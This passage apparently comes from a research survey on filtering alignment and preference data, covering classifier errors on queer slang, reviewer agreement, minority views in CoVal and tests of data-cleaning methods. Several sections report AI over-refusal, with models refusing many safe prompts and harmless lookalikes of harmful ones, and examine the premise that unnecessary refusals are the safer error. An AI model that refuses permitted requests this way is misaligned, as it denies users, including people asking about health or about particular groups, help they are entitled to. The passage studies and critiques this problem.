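A model's loss can also understate the damage from filtering. Suppose a filter keeps one in a hundred documents of some kind, and the model learns the filtered mix exactly. By the selection formula, the probability of each such document falls by at most a factor of 100. The document's total loss therefore rises by at most ln 100, or about 4.6, which is less than 0.01 per token in a 500-token document. Welbl and colleagues prove a similar bound for filters on a model's output, and warn that a small gap in loss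 doesn't imply a small bias.

Both human raters and the classifier rated the filtered models' text as less toxic. But after the strongest interventions, raters judged most of the outputs that still had high toxicity scores to be harmless. Among the strictest model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who checks a filter with the classifier used to build it would take those scores as a reason to filter more.

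More recent classifiers make similar mistakes. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann et al., 2025) collected 3,405 harmless sentences containing queer slang from subtitles, podcasts and Reddit, and community members checked a sample. At a threshold of 0.5, the hate-speech classifier used to build Dolma, an open pretraining dataset, flagged 7.81% of them. HateBERT, a classifier designed to catch implicit hate, flagged 31.16%. Reclaimed slurs scored highest, but harmless expressions such as "throw shade" could score as high.

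The researchers also tested the classifiers on 395 harmful and 395 harmless sentences. HateBERT had a recall of 80% and a precision of 72%, which means it flagged about 31% of the harmless sentences. If only 1% of the sentences had been harmful, as in the example above, its precision would have been under 3%. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how a filter will behave on real data.

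Veloso and colleagues found no sign in Dolma that toxicity filters are why models handle queer slang badly. For each slang term, they compared the scores from Dolma's filters with how well a model trained on Dolma predicted sentences containing the term. Toxicity scores did not correlate significantly with the model's performance, but the model did worse on terms whose sentences scored low for quality. The researchers suggest that quality filters may be removing the slang. The correlation doesn't establish this, because unconventional writing could both score low and be hard to predict even if no filter had removed any of it. It does suggest that a developer who audits only the toxicity filter may miss the cause of the problem.

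### Sorting flagged prompts in Apertus

The Apertus team used a classifier to find ideologically controversial prompts in its alignment data, meaning prompts whose answers depend on a person's values. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) calls this step "ideological-sensitivity filtering". The team first collected 800 labels from volunteers at two Swiss universities and tested several models and instructions against those labels. It chose Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and used it to label the full set.

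The chosen classifier agreed with the human labels 73% of the time. The volunteers were unanimous on only 52% of the items, and any two of them agreed 66% of the time, so no classifier could have agreed with all of them. Since the team used the same labels to choose the classifier, 73% may be slightly too high.

The classifier in *Apertus* had an error rate of 27% when checked against human labels. Its mistakes did less harm than they would in a filter that deletes records, because the team used it to sort prompts. They kept the flagged prompts and added others from two collections of toxic and controversial conversations, for a total of 72,698. For these controversial prompts, a language model scored each response from 1 to 9 on how well it followed the Swiss AI Charter. An existing reward model scored responses to the remaining 380,537 prompts. A wrongly flagged question about tax law,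 for example, would still reach training, but with its responses scored by the language model instead of the reward model.

### Are false removals the safer error?

Many developers accept false removals as the price of safety. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Leaving one violation in the data does much more harm than losing one acceptable record.
2. The acceptable records that remain can teach the model whatever the lost ones would have taught.
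3. A developer can add missing knowledge later, but can hardly make a model forget something.
4. A model with too few sensitive examples will refuse or answer cautiously, and an unnecessary refusal does little harm.

If all four hold, a low threshold is the right choice.

The claim about relative harm is plausible for the worst material. In the base-rate example, the filter is worthwhile if keeping a violation is at least 2.1 times as harmful as losing an acceptable conversation. Instructions for a weapon easily meet that threshold, but a swear word probably doesn't, and the same content policy may prohibit both. The claim also applies to violating responses, not to records where the prompt violates the policy and the response is a good refusal. Keeping those records makes the model safer. The section on trained models covers the evidence on how far removing violating responses suppresses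 the behaviour.

If the false removals were random, the remaining 97,020 acceptable conversations would be an ample substitute for 99,000. Experiments by Welbl and colleagues suggest that they are not random, and by Feldman's argument, losing a record with few similar neighbours does more harm. Those results come from pretraining and from classifiers that assign labels, so this objection is still an inference for alignment data.

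OpenAI chose the threshold for DALL·E 2 on the premise that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. That is reassuring only if developers know what is missing, and they can't learn that from a 2% overall rate. Forgetting may also be easier than the premise assumes. For one of the methods they tested, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on non-toxic comments to make it forget toxic language. The model then wrote less of it, though it may have retained knowledge that it no longer displayed.

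The most direct evidence shows that refusals can do harm. Over-refusal means declining a request that the model should have answered. A nurse who can't get an answer about a dangerous dose has to look elsewhere, and a model that mostly refuses questions about one group of people treats that group worse than others. The GPT-2 model that Chehbouni and colleagues trained on all of HH refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 30% of those that mentioned young people.

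Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain how refusals spread from harmful prompts to harmless ones. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The models learned to refuse harmful requests but also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, such as "How to kill a python process". When a model trains on a refusal of prompt x, the change in its probability of refusing another prompt x′ is roughly proportional to K(x′, x), a measure of how similarly the two prompts affect the model's parameters. In a sample of 25 prompts of each kind, K between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes stayed high throughout training. Early in training, the probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form rose to about 10%.

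The refusals that a developer should keep can therefore cause over-refusal. Another objection to aggressive filtering is that if a filter also removes sensitive requests that the model answered properly, the model has no examples from which to learn the difference between these requests and harmful ones. Lu and colleagues tested the reverse by adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, taken from the XSTest test set, to the fine-tuning data. The table shows how often the models then answered similar harmless prompts from four other test sets, and how often they responded safely to harmful prompts.

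| Model | Lookalikes added | OR-Bench | OKTest | CoCoNot | PHTest | Safe on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 72% | 75% | 88% | 75% | 72% |
| | Yes | 69% | 76% | 90% | 75% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 34% | 87% | 87% | 80% | 95% |
| | Yes | 53% | 85% | 89% | 83% | 95% |
| Llama-3-8B | No | 59% | 89% | 94% | 85% | 93% |
| | Yes | 59% | 87% | 96% | 85% | 91% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless lookalikes greatly improved Qwen2.5-7B's score on OR-Bench but changed the other scores on such prompts by three points or less. Lookalikes from the same source had a larger effect when the model was first trained to represent them differently from harmful prompts. OR-Bench scores then rose to between 71% and 85%, and the models remained about as safe or became safer. The two larger models' general answers got slightly worse, since a judge preferred them to the original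 fine-tuned model's answers only 46% of the time. Lookalikes are evidently useful, but models may not learn much from them through ordinary fine-tuning.

However, adding examples differs from filtering them out, and the closest thing to a removal experiment on alignment data suggests the opposite. Chehbouni and colleagues deleted every HH record whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young", and retrained their models.

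| Model | Training data | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | All of HH | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| | Identity terms removed | 49.2% | 23.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | All of HH | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| | Identity terms removed | 39.3% | 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | All of HH | 62.5% | 26.0% |
| | Identity terms removed | 59.3% | 21.4% |

Over-refusal fell in two of the three models, although the filter had removed sensitive material. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell too, so the models did not get much better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. GPT-2 Large refused fewer prompts of both kinds. The researchers report no baseline that removes data at random, and they counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which would also count some failed answers as refusals.

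This result doesn't refute the objection about practice, because the effect of deleting records depends on how they answered their prompts. In HH, words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part, where people were trying to provoke the model and few of the preferred responses were good answers. Deleting those records removed examples that linked the words to evasion. In ordinary chats, a filter triggered by sensitive words would also delete useful answers, such as a clear reply to the nurse, and would probably make over-refusal worse. Neither team tested this, which would require removing permitted sensitive conversations from a chat dataset and comparing the result with random removal.

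## Manual review and disagreement between people

Testing whether a filter deletes acceptable conversations about sensitive topics requires deciding which conversations are acceptable. Developers usually have human reviewers decide this, then judge automatic filters against the reviewers' decisions. But reviewers can only find errors in the records they read, and they sometimes disagree about what counts as an error.

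### What each kind of review can find

Which errors reviewers can find depends on where their records come from:

| Records that people read | Can they find missed defects? | Can they find false removals? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything collected | Yes | Yes |
| A random sample of everything collected | Yes, unless rare | Yes, unless rare |
| Only what a filter flagged | No | Yes |
| Only what a filter kept | Yes | No |

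Reading only flagged records takes little time because there are few of them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a collection of 40 million preference pairs from public sources and the reward models trained on part of it. A language model scanned the pairs for personal information, flagged 28,197 and graded each from 0 to 3 for sensitivity. People then checked a random sample from each grade. They found no genuine personal information in the samples from the two lowest grades, which contained 83% of the flagged pairs, so most of the flags were probably false alarms. The check could not find personal information that the scan had missed, such as a home address, because people read only flagged pairs.

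The team looked harder for missed defects when it removed overlaps with test questions. Its first search looked for runs of 13 words that also appeared in a test prompt, and manual inspection showed that about 23% of the matches were harmless. It then searched for runs as short as five words, in the responses as well as the prompts, and a language model judged that none of the new matches was a real overlap. A looser second search is an easy way to look for missed defects, though it finds only those that resemble what the filter already targets.

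Annotators who reviewed the preference data for Bielik, a Polish language model, saw only the records that earlier filters had kept. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built a set of 72,000 preference records. Language models scored each response from 0 to 10. The team discarded a pair if the two scores were less than two points apart, and swapped the labels if the rejected response had the higher score. After another step removed malformed records, annotators reviewed all the remaining records, corrected wrong labels and adjusted scores.

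That review could catch many kinds of defect and undo a mistaken swap, but it could not recover a good pair that the score rule had deleted. Suppose two answers to a legal question score 8 and 7 because both are fluent, but one cites a repealed law. A lawyer would see a large difference, but the rule would delete the pair before a lawyer could read it. The loss may have mattered less for Bielik, whose developers mainly wanted a consistent style.

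Correcting a record instead of deleting it, as Bielik's annotators did, keeps the prompt in the dataset, so the mix of topics doesn't change. Similarly, *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in language models that judge other models, removed any rater who repeatedly failed attention checks but had other raters redo that person's records. Correction works best for a local fault, such as a reversed label or a stray name. It takes longer than deletion when a response needs rewriting, and it can introduce the reviewer's own mistakes.

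### How many records to read

If a share p of the records contain an error, the chance that n records drawn at random contain none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of records contain errors, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing none. A reviewer who finds no errors in such a sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For a sample of n records with no errors, the limit is roughly 3/n.

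This calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every error. A reviewer who notices half of them can rule out only rates above about 2%. The limit applies only to the dataset as a whole. In a set of 100,000 records, an error rate just under 1% means almost 1,000 bad records, and they could all be of one rare kind.

The same formula gives the chance that a sample of deleted records misses a rare kind of record. If requests for contracts make up 1% of what a filter removed, a random sample of 200 removed records has a 13% chance of containing none. That chance falls to 5% with a sample of 300 and to 1% with about 460.

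Even so, deleted records are the best place to look for false removals. In the earlier policy filter example, 300 of the 2,930 removed conversations were acceptable ones about health. A sample of 200 removed conversations would contain about 20 of these wrongly removed conversations. A sample of 300 from all 100,000 collected conversations would contain fewer than one on average and have a 41% chance of containing none.

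Liu and colleagues estimate that labelling a preference pair cost them $0.10 to $0.70. At those rates, reviewing a sample of 300 pairs would cost at most $210, while reviewing all of the roughly 14 million pairs they left out of their main training set would have cost at least $1.4 million.

### A dataset whose author excluded nothing

Reading everything is practical for a small collection. *Building the Ipseome* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey in which 611 American adults answered the question "Who am I?" in their own words. The answers are for identity research rather than model training, but they raised questions that a data reviewer would recognise.

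Jones read every answer in full, deleted three sentences in which people gave their names or initials, and excluded no one. Some respondents described abuse. Jones kept their answers because they had chosen to write them knowing the data would be public, and because withholding them seemed likely to do more harm than good. Jones also kept answers that ignored the requested format, since their length and form could be informative.

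Two answers obviously came from a chatbot, and others looked suspicious. Jones kept them all too, arguing that nobody can reliably tell machine text from human text. Any attempt to remove the machine-written answers would have missed some and deleted some that people wrote. Keeping everything lets other researchers apply their own criteria and estimate how common machine-written answers are.

This reasoning suits a public archive better than a training set, because a researcher can ignore a suspicious answer but a model learns from every record in its training data. Being unsure about the doubtful answers is also a weak reason to keep the two obvious ones. A developer could still follow part of Jones's example by storing the full collection and marking suspicious records, so that a later reviewer can reverse the decision to leave them out of training.

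### What agreement between reviewers measures

When two people review the same records, developers often report how far they agree. The raw percentage can mislead, because two reviewers who reject very little will agree on most records by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of records on which the reviewers agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed if each had rejected the same number of records but chosen them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

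*BAIT* (2026), a study of wording in news articles that can trigger cognitive biases, shows how large the correction for chance agreement can be. Two annotators looked for appeals to the bandwagon effect, people's tendency to believe what others believe. They agreed on 45 of 50 articles, but one had marked only three articles and the other four, and the counts imply that they marked only one of the same articles. Chance alone would have given 87% agreement, so kappa was (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. Similarly, if two reviewers looking for rare defects in training data each reject a different 5% of the records, they agree on 90% of the records without rejecting any of the same ones.

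The pattern of disagreement can be more useful than the agreement score. For negativity bias, one annotator marked 24 articles and the other marked 11, which suggests that they used different thresholds. A developer can often fix that by clarifying the rule. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measures of agreement, lists vague instructions, too little training and a subjective task as possible reasons for low agreement.

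High agreement shows that reviewers apply the same standard, but the standard may be wrong. Suppose the guidelines tell reviewers to reject any message that contains a threat. Two careful reviewers would both reject a message from a woman who asks about a restraining order and quotes her former partner's threats. They could delete every legitimate record of this kind and still have a kappa of 1, which means perfect agreement.

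Developers can also lose legitimate disagreement when they choose reviewers. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), one of the four criteria OpenAI used to select data labellers was how well they agreed with its researchers. Such a test screens out careless applicants, but it can also exclude someone who would notice what the researchers had missed.

Comparing reviewers with experts reveals only errors that the experts can recognize. The raters in *Play Favorites* matched a more experienced team's answers 91% of the time on average. This is good evidence that the raters understood the guidelines, but both teams had trained on them, so the comparison could not test whether the guidelines were sound.

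*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) discusses a different check, discriminant validity, which tests whether labels correlate too strongly with something they are not supposed to measure. For instance, a developer could check whether reviewers reject answers in dialect more often than equally good answers in standard English. The annotation practitioners interviewed for the study did not report making such checks.

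### Human checks of automatic decisions

Liu and colleagues used human judgement to check both the labels that their filter accepted and those it reversed. People first verified preference pairs under a detailed protocol, and the team trained a "gold" reward model only on those pairs. For the much larger unverified pool, the filter kept a pair if its label agreed with the gold model and with either a second reward model or a group of language models. The team then tried reversing the labels of the pairs that failed.

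To test these decisions, the team drew random samples of kept and reversed pairs and asked people which response was better. It also tested other reward models as filters.

| Reward model used as the filter | People agreed with the kept label | People agreed with the reversed label |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Earlier model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
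| Both earlier models | 71% | 60% |
| Second model alone | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model alone | 84% | 88% |
| Second and gold models | 86% | 92% |

People disagreed with even the best filter on 14% of the labels it kept and 8% of those it reversed. At the 8% rate, reversing all 14 million discarded pairs would make about 1.1 million correct labels wrong. The two earlier models did no better together than the larger one did alone. They belong to the same series and probably make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement adds little evidence.

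The figures are encouraging for clear-cut pairs but less informative about contested ones. Liu and colleagues don't give the sample sizes, and they estimate that only 6.2% of their pairs are highly controversial. If the filter had been right about only half of those, instead of handling them as well as the rest, the 92% figure would have dropped by less than three points. During the earlier verification, annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs, and the team discarded any pair for which an annotator couldn't tell which response was better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences and that some of the discarded pairs may be correct and useful.

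Their work also shows how much reviewers depend on tools. The verification protocol let people use search engines and language models but required them to make the final decision themselves. When people relabelled verified pairs without language models to help with facts and specialist knowledge, they matched the original labels on only 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. A reviewer who can't look things up may reject a correct but surprising answer, the kind of legitimate outlier that manual review should protect.

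Better tools also seem to have improved the resulting reward models. The average test score started at 71.0. It rose by 0.4 points with pairs that people had reviewed without help, by 1.1 with pairs reviewed using notes on what a good answer should contain, and by 3.2 with pairs reviewed under the full protocol. Each review method was applied to a different group of pairs, and models trained on these groups before review had differed by up to 0.6 points, so only the gain from the full protocol clearly stands out.

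### Careless raters and sincere dissenters

A rater who often disagrees with everyone else may be careless or have a different view. Many methods for finding careless raters assume that they answer more or less at random. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), for example, models a rater as either judging a pair carefully or flipping a coin. If that assumption is right, frequent disagreement is a useful sign of carelessness.

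Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found in *Balancing Quality and Variation* that real careless raters often behave differently. They needed datasets that still contained the answers of known spammers, people whom the original researchers had excluded for failing quality checks. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered were suitable, partly because researchers rarely keep such answers. In one, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language, and 19 of them were spammers. In the other, 207 crowdworkers answered 16 questions about their work, and 40 of them were spammers.

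The team used three common methods to rank the raters by reliability, then removed the lowest-ranked. On the crowdworker survey, no method classified raters more accurately than removing nobody. On the harmful-language data, two methods helped, but they worked best when they removed only the bottom 2–4% of raters. Removing more eventually moved the average answers away from those of the sincere raters. The team recommends removing fewer than 5% of raters this way, even though spammers made up 15% and 19% of the two groups.

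Most spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, and a method based on agreement can favor them. If the majority answer is "not harmful" for 80% of the items, someone who clicks "not harmful" every time agrees with the majority 80% of the time. A careful rater who sincerely disagrees on a quarter of the items agrees only 75% of the time, so the method would remove the careful rater first.

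Fleisig and colleagues suggest using other evidence, such as how long a person spent on each item and whether they passed test questions with clear answers. These checks can also be wrong, and the spammer labels in both datasets came from such checks. Neither dataset contains preference pairs, but raters comparing two responses can also click the same side every time.

Another approach is to check whether dissenters agree with one another. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that allows each group of raters to have its own correct label for an item. Raters lose credit for disagreeing with their group's label, but not for disagreeing with the overall majority. In simulations with a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%, the model's estimates of each rater's competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older method that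 assumes one correct label for everyone.

The model needs many more labels per item to identify the view of a small minority. When the minority made up 30% of raters, the model identified its view correctly 92% of the time with five labels per item. When the minority made up 10%, the model needed more than 15. With five randomly assigned raters, there is a 59% chance that none comes from a group that makes up 10% of the pool. The method can't be used on a preference pair with only one label, because it works by comparing labels.

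The simulations may also overstate how well NUTMEG works, because the careless raters in them answered at random. On real data, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's ratings of politeness better than models trained on other labels, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. NUTMEG also requires each rater's group membership, and it can misclassify a lone dissenter within a group as a careless rater.

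Disagreement can also come from working conditions or how the question is asked. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the same person may judge differently as their state changes while they work, so inconsistency isn't necessarily a sign of insincerity. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), raters could select more than one acceptable response, and doing so was the most common choice across 321 judgements. If they had been allowed only one, some would have been counted as a minority despite finding the majority's choice acceptable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends giving raters an "unsure" option and not penalising them for using it.

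Once a developer has identified a minority, a filter can even favour its distinctive judgements. Liu and colleagues treated a label that contradicted their reward models as a probable error. To train a reward model for a particular cultural group, *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) instead keeps the group's labels that contradict a general reward model's preferences and discards those that match, leaving between a third and a half of the data. Careless labels also tend to contradict the general model, so this filter risks keeping them too. If 5% of the original labels were mistakes and nearly all of them survived, they would make up 10–15% of the remaining data.

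### Minority views in CoVal

Cleaning a set of sincere judgements to find consensus can remove minority views, even when it is done carefully. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that OpenAI published in both full and pruned versions, so some of this loss is visible.

About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts on value-laden subjects. They then rated six criteria for a good response from −10 to 10, with negative ratings for things a response should avoid, and could add their own criteria.

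Language models first removed low-quality criteria. Some were just comments, such as "+1" or "I like this". Others were unclear, irrelevant to the prompt, too subjective to apply, or contradictory, such as a demand to be neutral and also take a side. About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained. Most of the removals sound reasonable, but the researchers warn that the models' quirks can affect which criteria they judge ambiguous or conflicting.

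CoVal-full contains all the criteria that survived filtering, an average of 15.4 per prompt, including some that conflict. For CoVal-core, language models and human reviewers merged similar criteria and kept up to four compatible ones per prompt with high average ratings. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full set includes a request to avoid religious commentary and another to include relevant Islamic context, but the core set includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

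The team then tested how well each version of CoVal predicted people's rankings. A new study with 982 participants covered 140 of the prompts, with three responses to each. The researchers averaged the participants' rankings into a crowd ranking, then counted how often each version ordered a pair of responses as the crowd did. CoVal-full matched the crowd on 75% of pairs and CoVal-core on 76%, compared with 50% by chance. The two versions agreed with each other on about 90% of pairs.

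Testing a set of criteria against the crowd's average ranking can't show whether minority views survived pruning. Suppose eight people rank three responses A, B, C, and two rank them C, B, A. The average positions are 1.4 for A, 2.0 for B and 2.6 for C, so the crowd ranking is A, B, C. If a developer deletes everything the two dissenters contributed, the crowd ranking stays the same. A set of criteria that reflects only the majority then scores 100%, even though it gets every pair wrong for the two dissenters.

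Both versions of CoVal predicted an individual participant's choice between two responses only slightly more than 60% of the time, well below their agreement with the crowd. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found a similar effect in language models, where two models can have similar overall rankings even though some of the separate preferences behind those rankings conflict.

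The choice of responses made minority views even harder to detect. All three responses to each prompt were either the crowd's favourite from the first study or a rewritten version of it, so someone who wanted a very different answer could not choose one. The four original responses had covered a wider range of viewpoints, and with those responses CoVal-full matched the crowd slightly more often than CoVal-core (61% against 58%). The difference is small, and the same people had written the criteria and ranked the responses, but it suggests that the near-tie in the later study may depend on which responses people saw.

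The majority's preference isn't always the better guide. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that truthfulness was the value people requested most, yet they sometimes chose the answer with more errors. But a developer may have good reason to leave out some minority views. One CoVal prompt asks how to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Participants gave a negative average rating to the idea that the model should help as long as its advice stays within the law, and a developer could reasonably leave that idea out even if a few participants had favoured it.

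A researcher could find out whose views the pruning removed by comparing each version with the rankings of separate groups, including people who disagreed with the crowd in the first study. The ranked responses would need to include some that those people had asked for. If CoVal-core predicted the dissenters' choices much less accurately than CoVal-full did, that would show that the pruning had removed some of their views, even if both versions matched the crowd equally well.

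## How much filtering improves the trained model

A developer might accept losing some minority views, long documents and health questions if filtering improved the trained model. Filtering is claimed to improve the model overall by removing bad records, and to remove an unwanted behaviour by removing the records that show it. Researchers test both claims by training a model on the filtered dataset and comparing it with one trained on the full dataset or, better, on a random selection of the same size as the filtered one.

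### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

Yeh and Li ran the broadest test of the first claim. They applied 13 cleaning methods to four preference datasets: Anthropic's HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF (which pairs harmful prompts with labelled responses) and the much smaller HelpSteer2. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, on the preferred responses in each cleaned dataset and then ran DPO. They scored each finished model's answers with a reward model that had not been used in the cleaning.

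The methods filter the data in different ways. One has GPT-4o score both responses and flags the pair if the rejected one scores higher. Another has six public reward models vote on whether the label is wrong, and flags the pair on either a majority or a unanimous vote. A third trains reward models on the dataset itself and flags the pairs with the lowest margin between the preferred response's score and the rejected one's. A fourth divides the response's perplexity given the prompt by its perplexity without the prompt. It deletes pairs with a ratio above 1, where the prompt doesn't help to predict the response, and those with the lowest ratios, where the response was too easy to predict. Two more keep only 6,000 prompts, chosen for complexity or variety.

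The table gives the average reward after six of the eight methods that delete pairs.

| Pairs deleted | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Majority vote against the label | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Unanimous vote against the label | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| GPT-4o disagrees with the label | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
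| Smallest reward gap | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Extreme perplexity ratio | 3.972 | 3.843 | 6.244 | 5.826 |
| All but the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |

Majority voting raised the score on all four datasets. Across all eight deletion methods, though, the score rose in 19 of 32 cases and fell in 13, so an arbitrarily chosen method helps only a little more than half the time.

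Unanimous voting on PKU-SafeRLHF produced the oddest result. It deletes only pairs that majority voting would also delete, yet it lowered the score by 3.0 points, while majority voting raised it by 2.2. The quality of the deleted pairs can't explain this difference by itself. Two other reward models also ranked the model trained after unanimous voting below the one trained on uncleaned data, so the drop isn't specific to one scorer. A developer therefore can't assume that a more cautious version of a good filter is safe.

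Majority voting also raised the score in 30 of the 32 combinations of dataset and preference-training algorithm that Yeh and Li tested. When they tried five different base models, it always helped on HH and PKU-SafeRLHF but in only five of ten cases on the other two datasets. HH has plenty to clean, since Chehbouni and colleagues found that many of its preferred responses were harmful.

### Deleting, relabelling and how much to remove

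Five of the methods have a version that reverses the label of a suspect pair instead of deleting the pair. Deletion scored higher in 16 of 20 comparisons, and reversal beat the uncleaned data in only three. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged. Many had weak prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no product data, which changing the label cannot fix. Some of the flagged pairs had correct labels, which reversal made wrong. Reversal may work better with a filter as accurate as the one in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, where people agreed with 92% of the reversed labels.

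Some pairs with weak prompts are still legitimate outliers, such as one in which the preferred response asks for the missing product data.

The researchers varied the share of pairs deleted for two of the methods. One method ranks pairs by reward gap, and the other by the gap between the two responses' perplexity ratios.

| Dataset and ranking | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
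| HH, reward gap | 6.001 | 6.143 | 5.931 | 6.333 | 6.057 |
| HH, perplexity gap | 6.001 | 6.060 | 5.784 | 5.817 | 5.798 |
| UltraFeedback, reward gap | 4.109 | 3.992 | 3.889 | 3.842 | 3.731 |
| UltraFeedback, perplexity gap | 4.109 | 4.165 | 3.719 | 3.708 | 3.992 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, reward gap | 6.318 | 5.998 | 6.482 | 5.884 | 5.870 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, perplexity gap | 6.318 | 7.105 | 6.322 | 6.929 | 6.719 |
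| HelpSteer2, reward gap | 6.509 | 5.657 | 6.534 | 6.401 | 6.544 |
| HelpSteer2, perplexity gap | 6.509 | 5.814 | 6.561 | 6.750 | 6.705 |

These scores give little support to Yeh and Li's conclusion that the best share of data to delete is between 20% and 30%, which is close to earlier estimates of the noise in HH. Deleting 20% or 30% gave the best result in three rows, 10% in three, and 40% in one. In the remaining row, the model did best with no deletion and got worse with every further cut.

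The other measure supports the conclusion better, but it makes every cleaning method look better than it is. GPT-4o compared 200 answers from each cleaned model with the uncleaned model's answers, and the published rate counts ties as wins. Two equally good models that tie on 20% of prompts would each score 60%. On UltraFeedback, deleting the pairs with the smallest reward gap scored 68% even though the average reward fell.

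### What an average score leaves out

Yeh and Li acknowledge that they have no ground truth for which pairs are bad, so the benchmark can't measure how many good pairs each method deletes. They also warn that automatic cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. Either loss would barely change an average reward, just as deleting the long documents barely changed the average test score in the earlier example.

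The scorer may also share the filter's biases, because reward model votes determined which pairs were deleted and a reward model graded the result. If reward models generally undervalue some kind of answer, the vote deletes pairs that favour it, and the grader doesn't penalise the trained model for lacking such answers. One of the two extra graders came from the same series as one of the voting models, but on UltraFeedback it still scored the model trained on uncleaned data above all 13 trained on cleaned data.

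The benchmark also lacks a random-removal baseline. Keeping only 6,000 complex prompts from HH discards about 96% of its 160,800 training pairs, yet the score rose from 6.001 to 6.720. Either those prompts were unusually good or a short run of DPO suits this test better than a long one. Training a model on 6,000 random pairs would distinguish between these explanations.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, compared targeted deletion with random deletion on a small scale. They trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, then used an influence function to estimate, without retraining, how each pair affected the model's error on 100 validation pairs. Retraining without the 10% of pairs estimated to be most harmful gave higher accuracy than deleting 10% at random. But accuracy was only 1.5 percentage points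 higher than with the full dataset, a difference that was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. A simpler ranking, based on how similar the training and validation pairs' gradients were, did about as well as chance at finding harmful pairs.

Deleting good pairs had a much larger effect. Removing the 30% of pairs that the simpler ranking marked as most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to that of random guessing. Although no sensible filter targets the most helpful pairs on purpose, mistakenly removing good pairs from this dataset could lower accuracy by much more than the small amount gained by removing bad ones.

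Sometimes removing bad labels would improve the model, but the filter can't identify them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) studies preference labels from ordinary users, some attentive and some not. When both responses came from the same model, DPO on all the labels produced a model that won 59% of comparisons with a baseline. Filtering out users who seemed inattentive left the win rate at 59%, while filtering with perfect knowledge of who was attentive raised it to 67%. Attentive users are hard to recognise when the two responses are about equally good, because even a careful choice then looks much like a random one.

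Removing low-quality examples may help more than removing label errors. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes building a DPO dataset with three filters: one for labels that contradict a reward model, one for quality and one for the type of task. Combining all three worked best, and the partial versions that filtered on quality generally beat the one that only removed contradictory labels. This is consistent with what the HelpSteer2 pairs flagged for removal looked like.

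### Removing one behaviour at a time

The second claim sounds safer than the first because the developer knows what to look for. In a 2026 Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee report testing this claim on Olmo 3. They started with the 7-billion-parameter model after midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that concentrates on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 records, a 1% sample of the data for Olmo 3 Think, after dropping every record over 8,192 tokens. To save computing time, they trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights.

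They chose seven behaviours that distinguished the fine-tuned model:

- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user.

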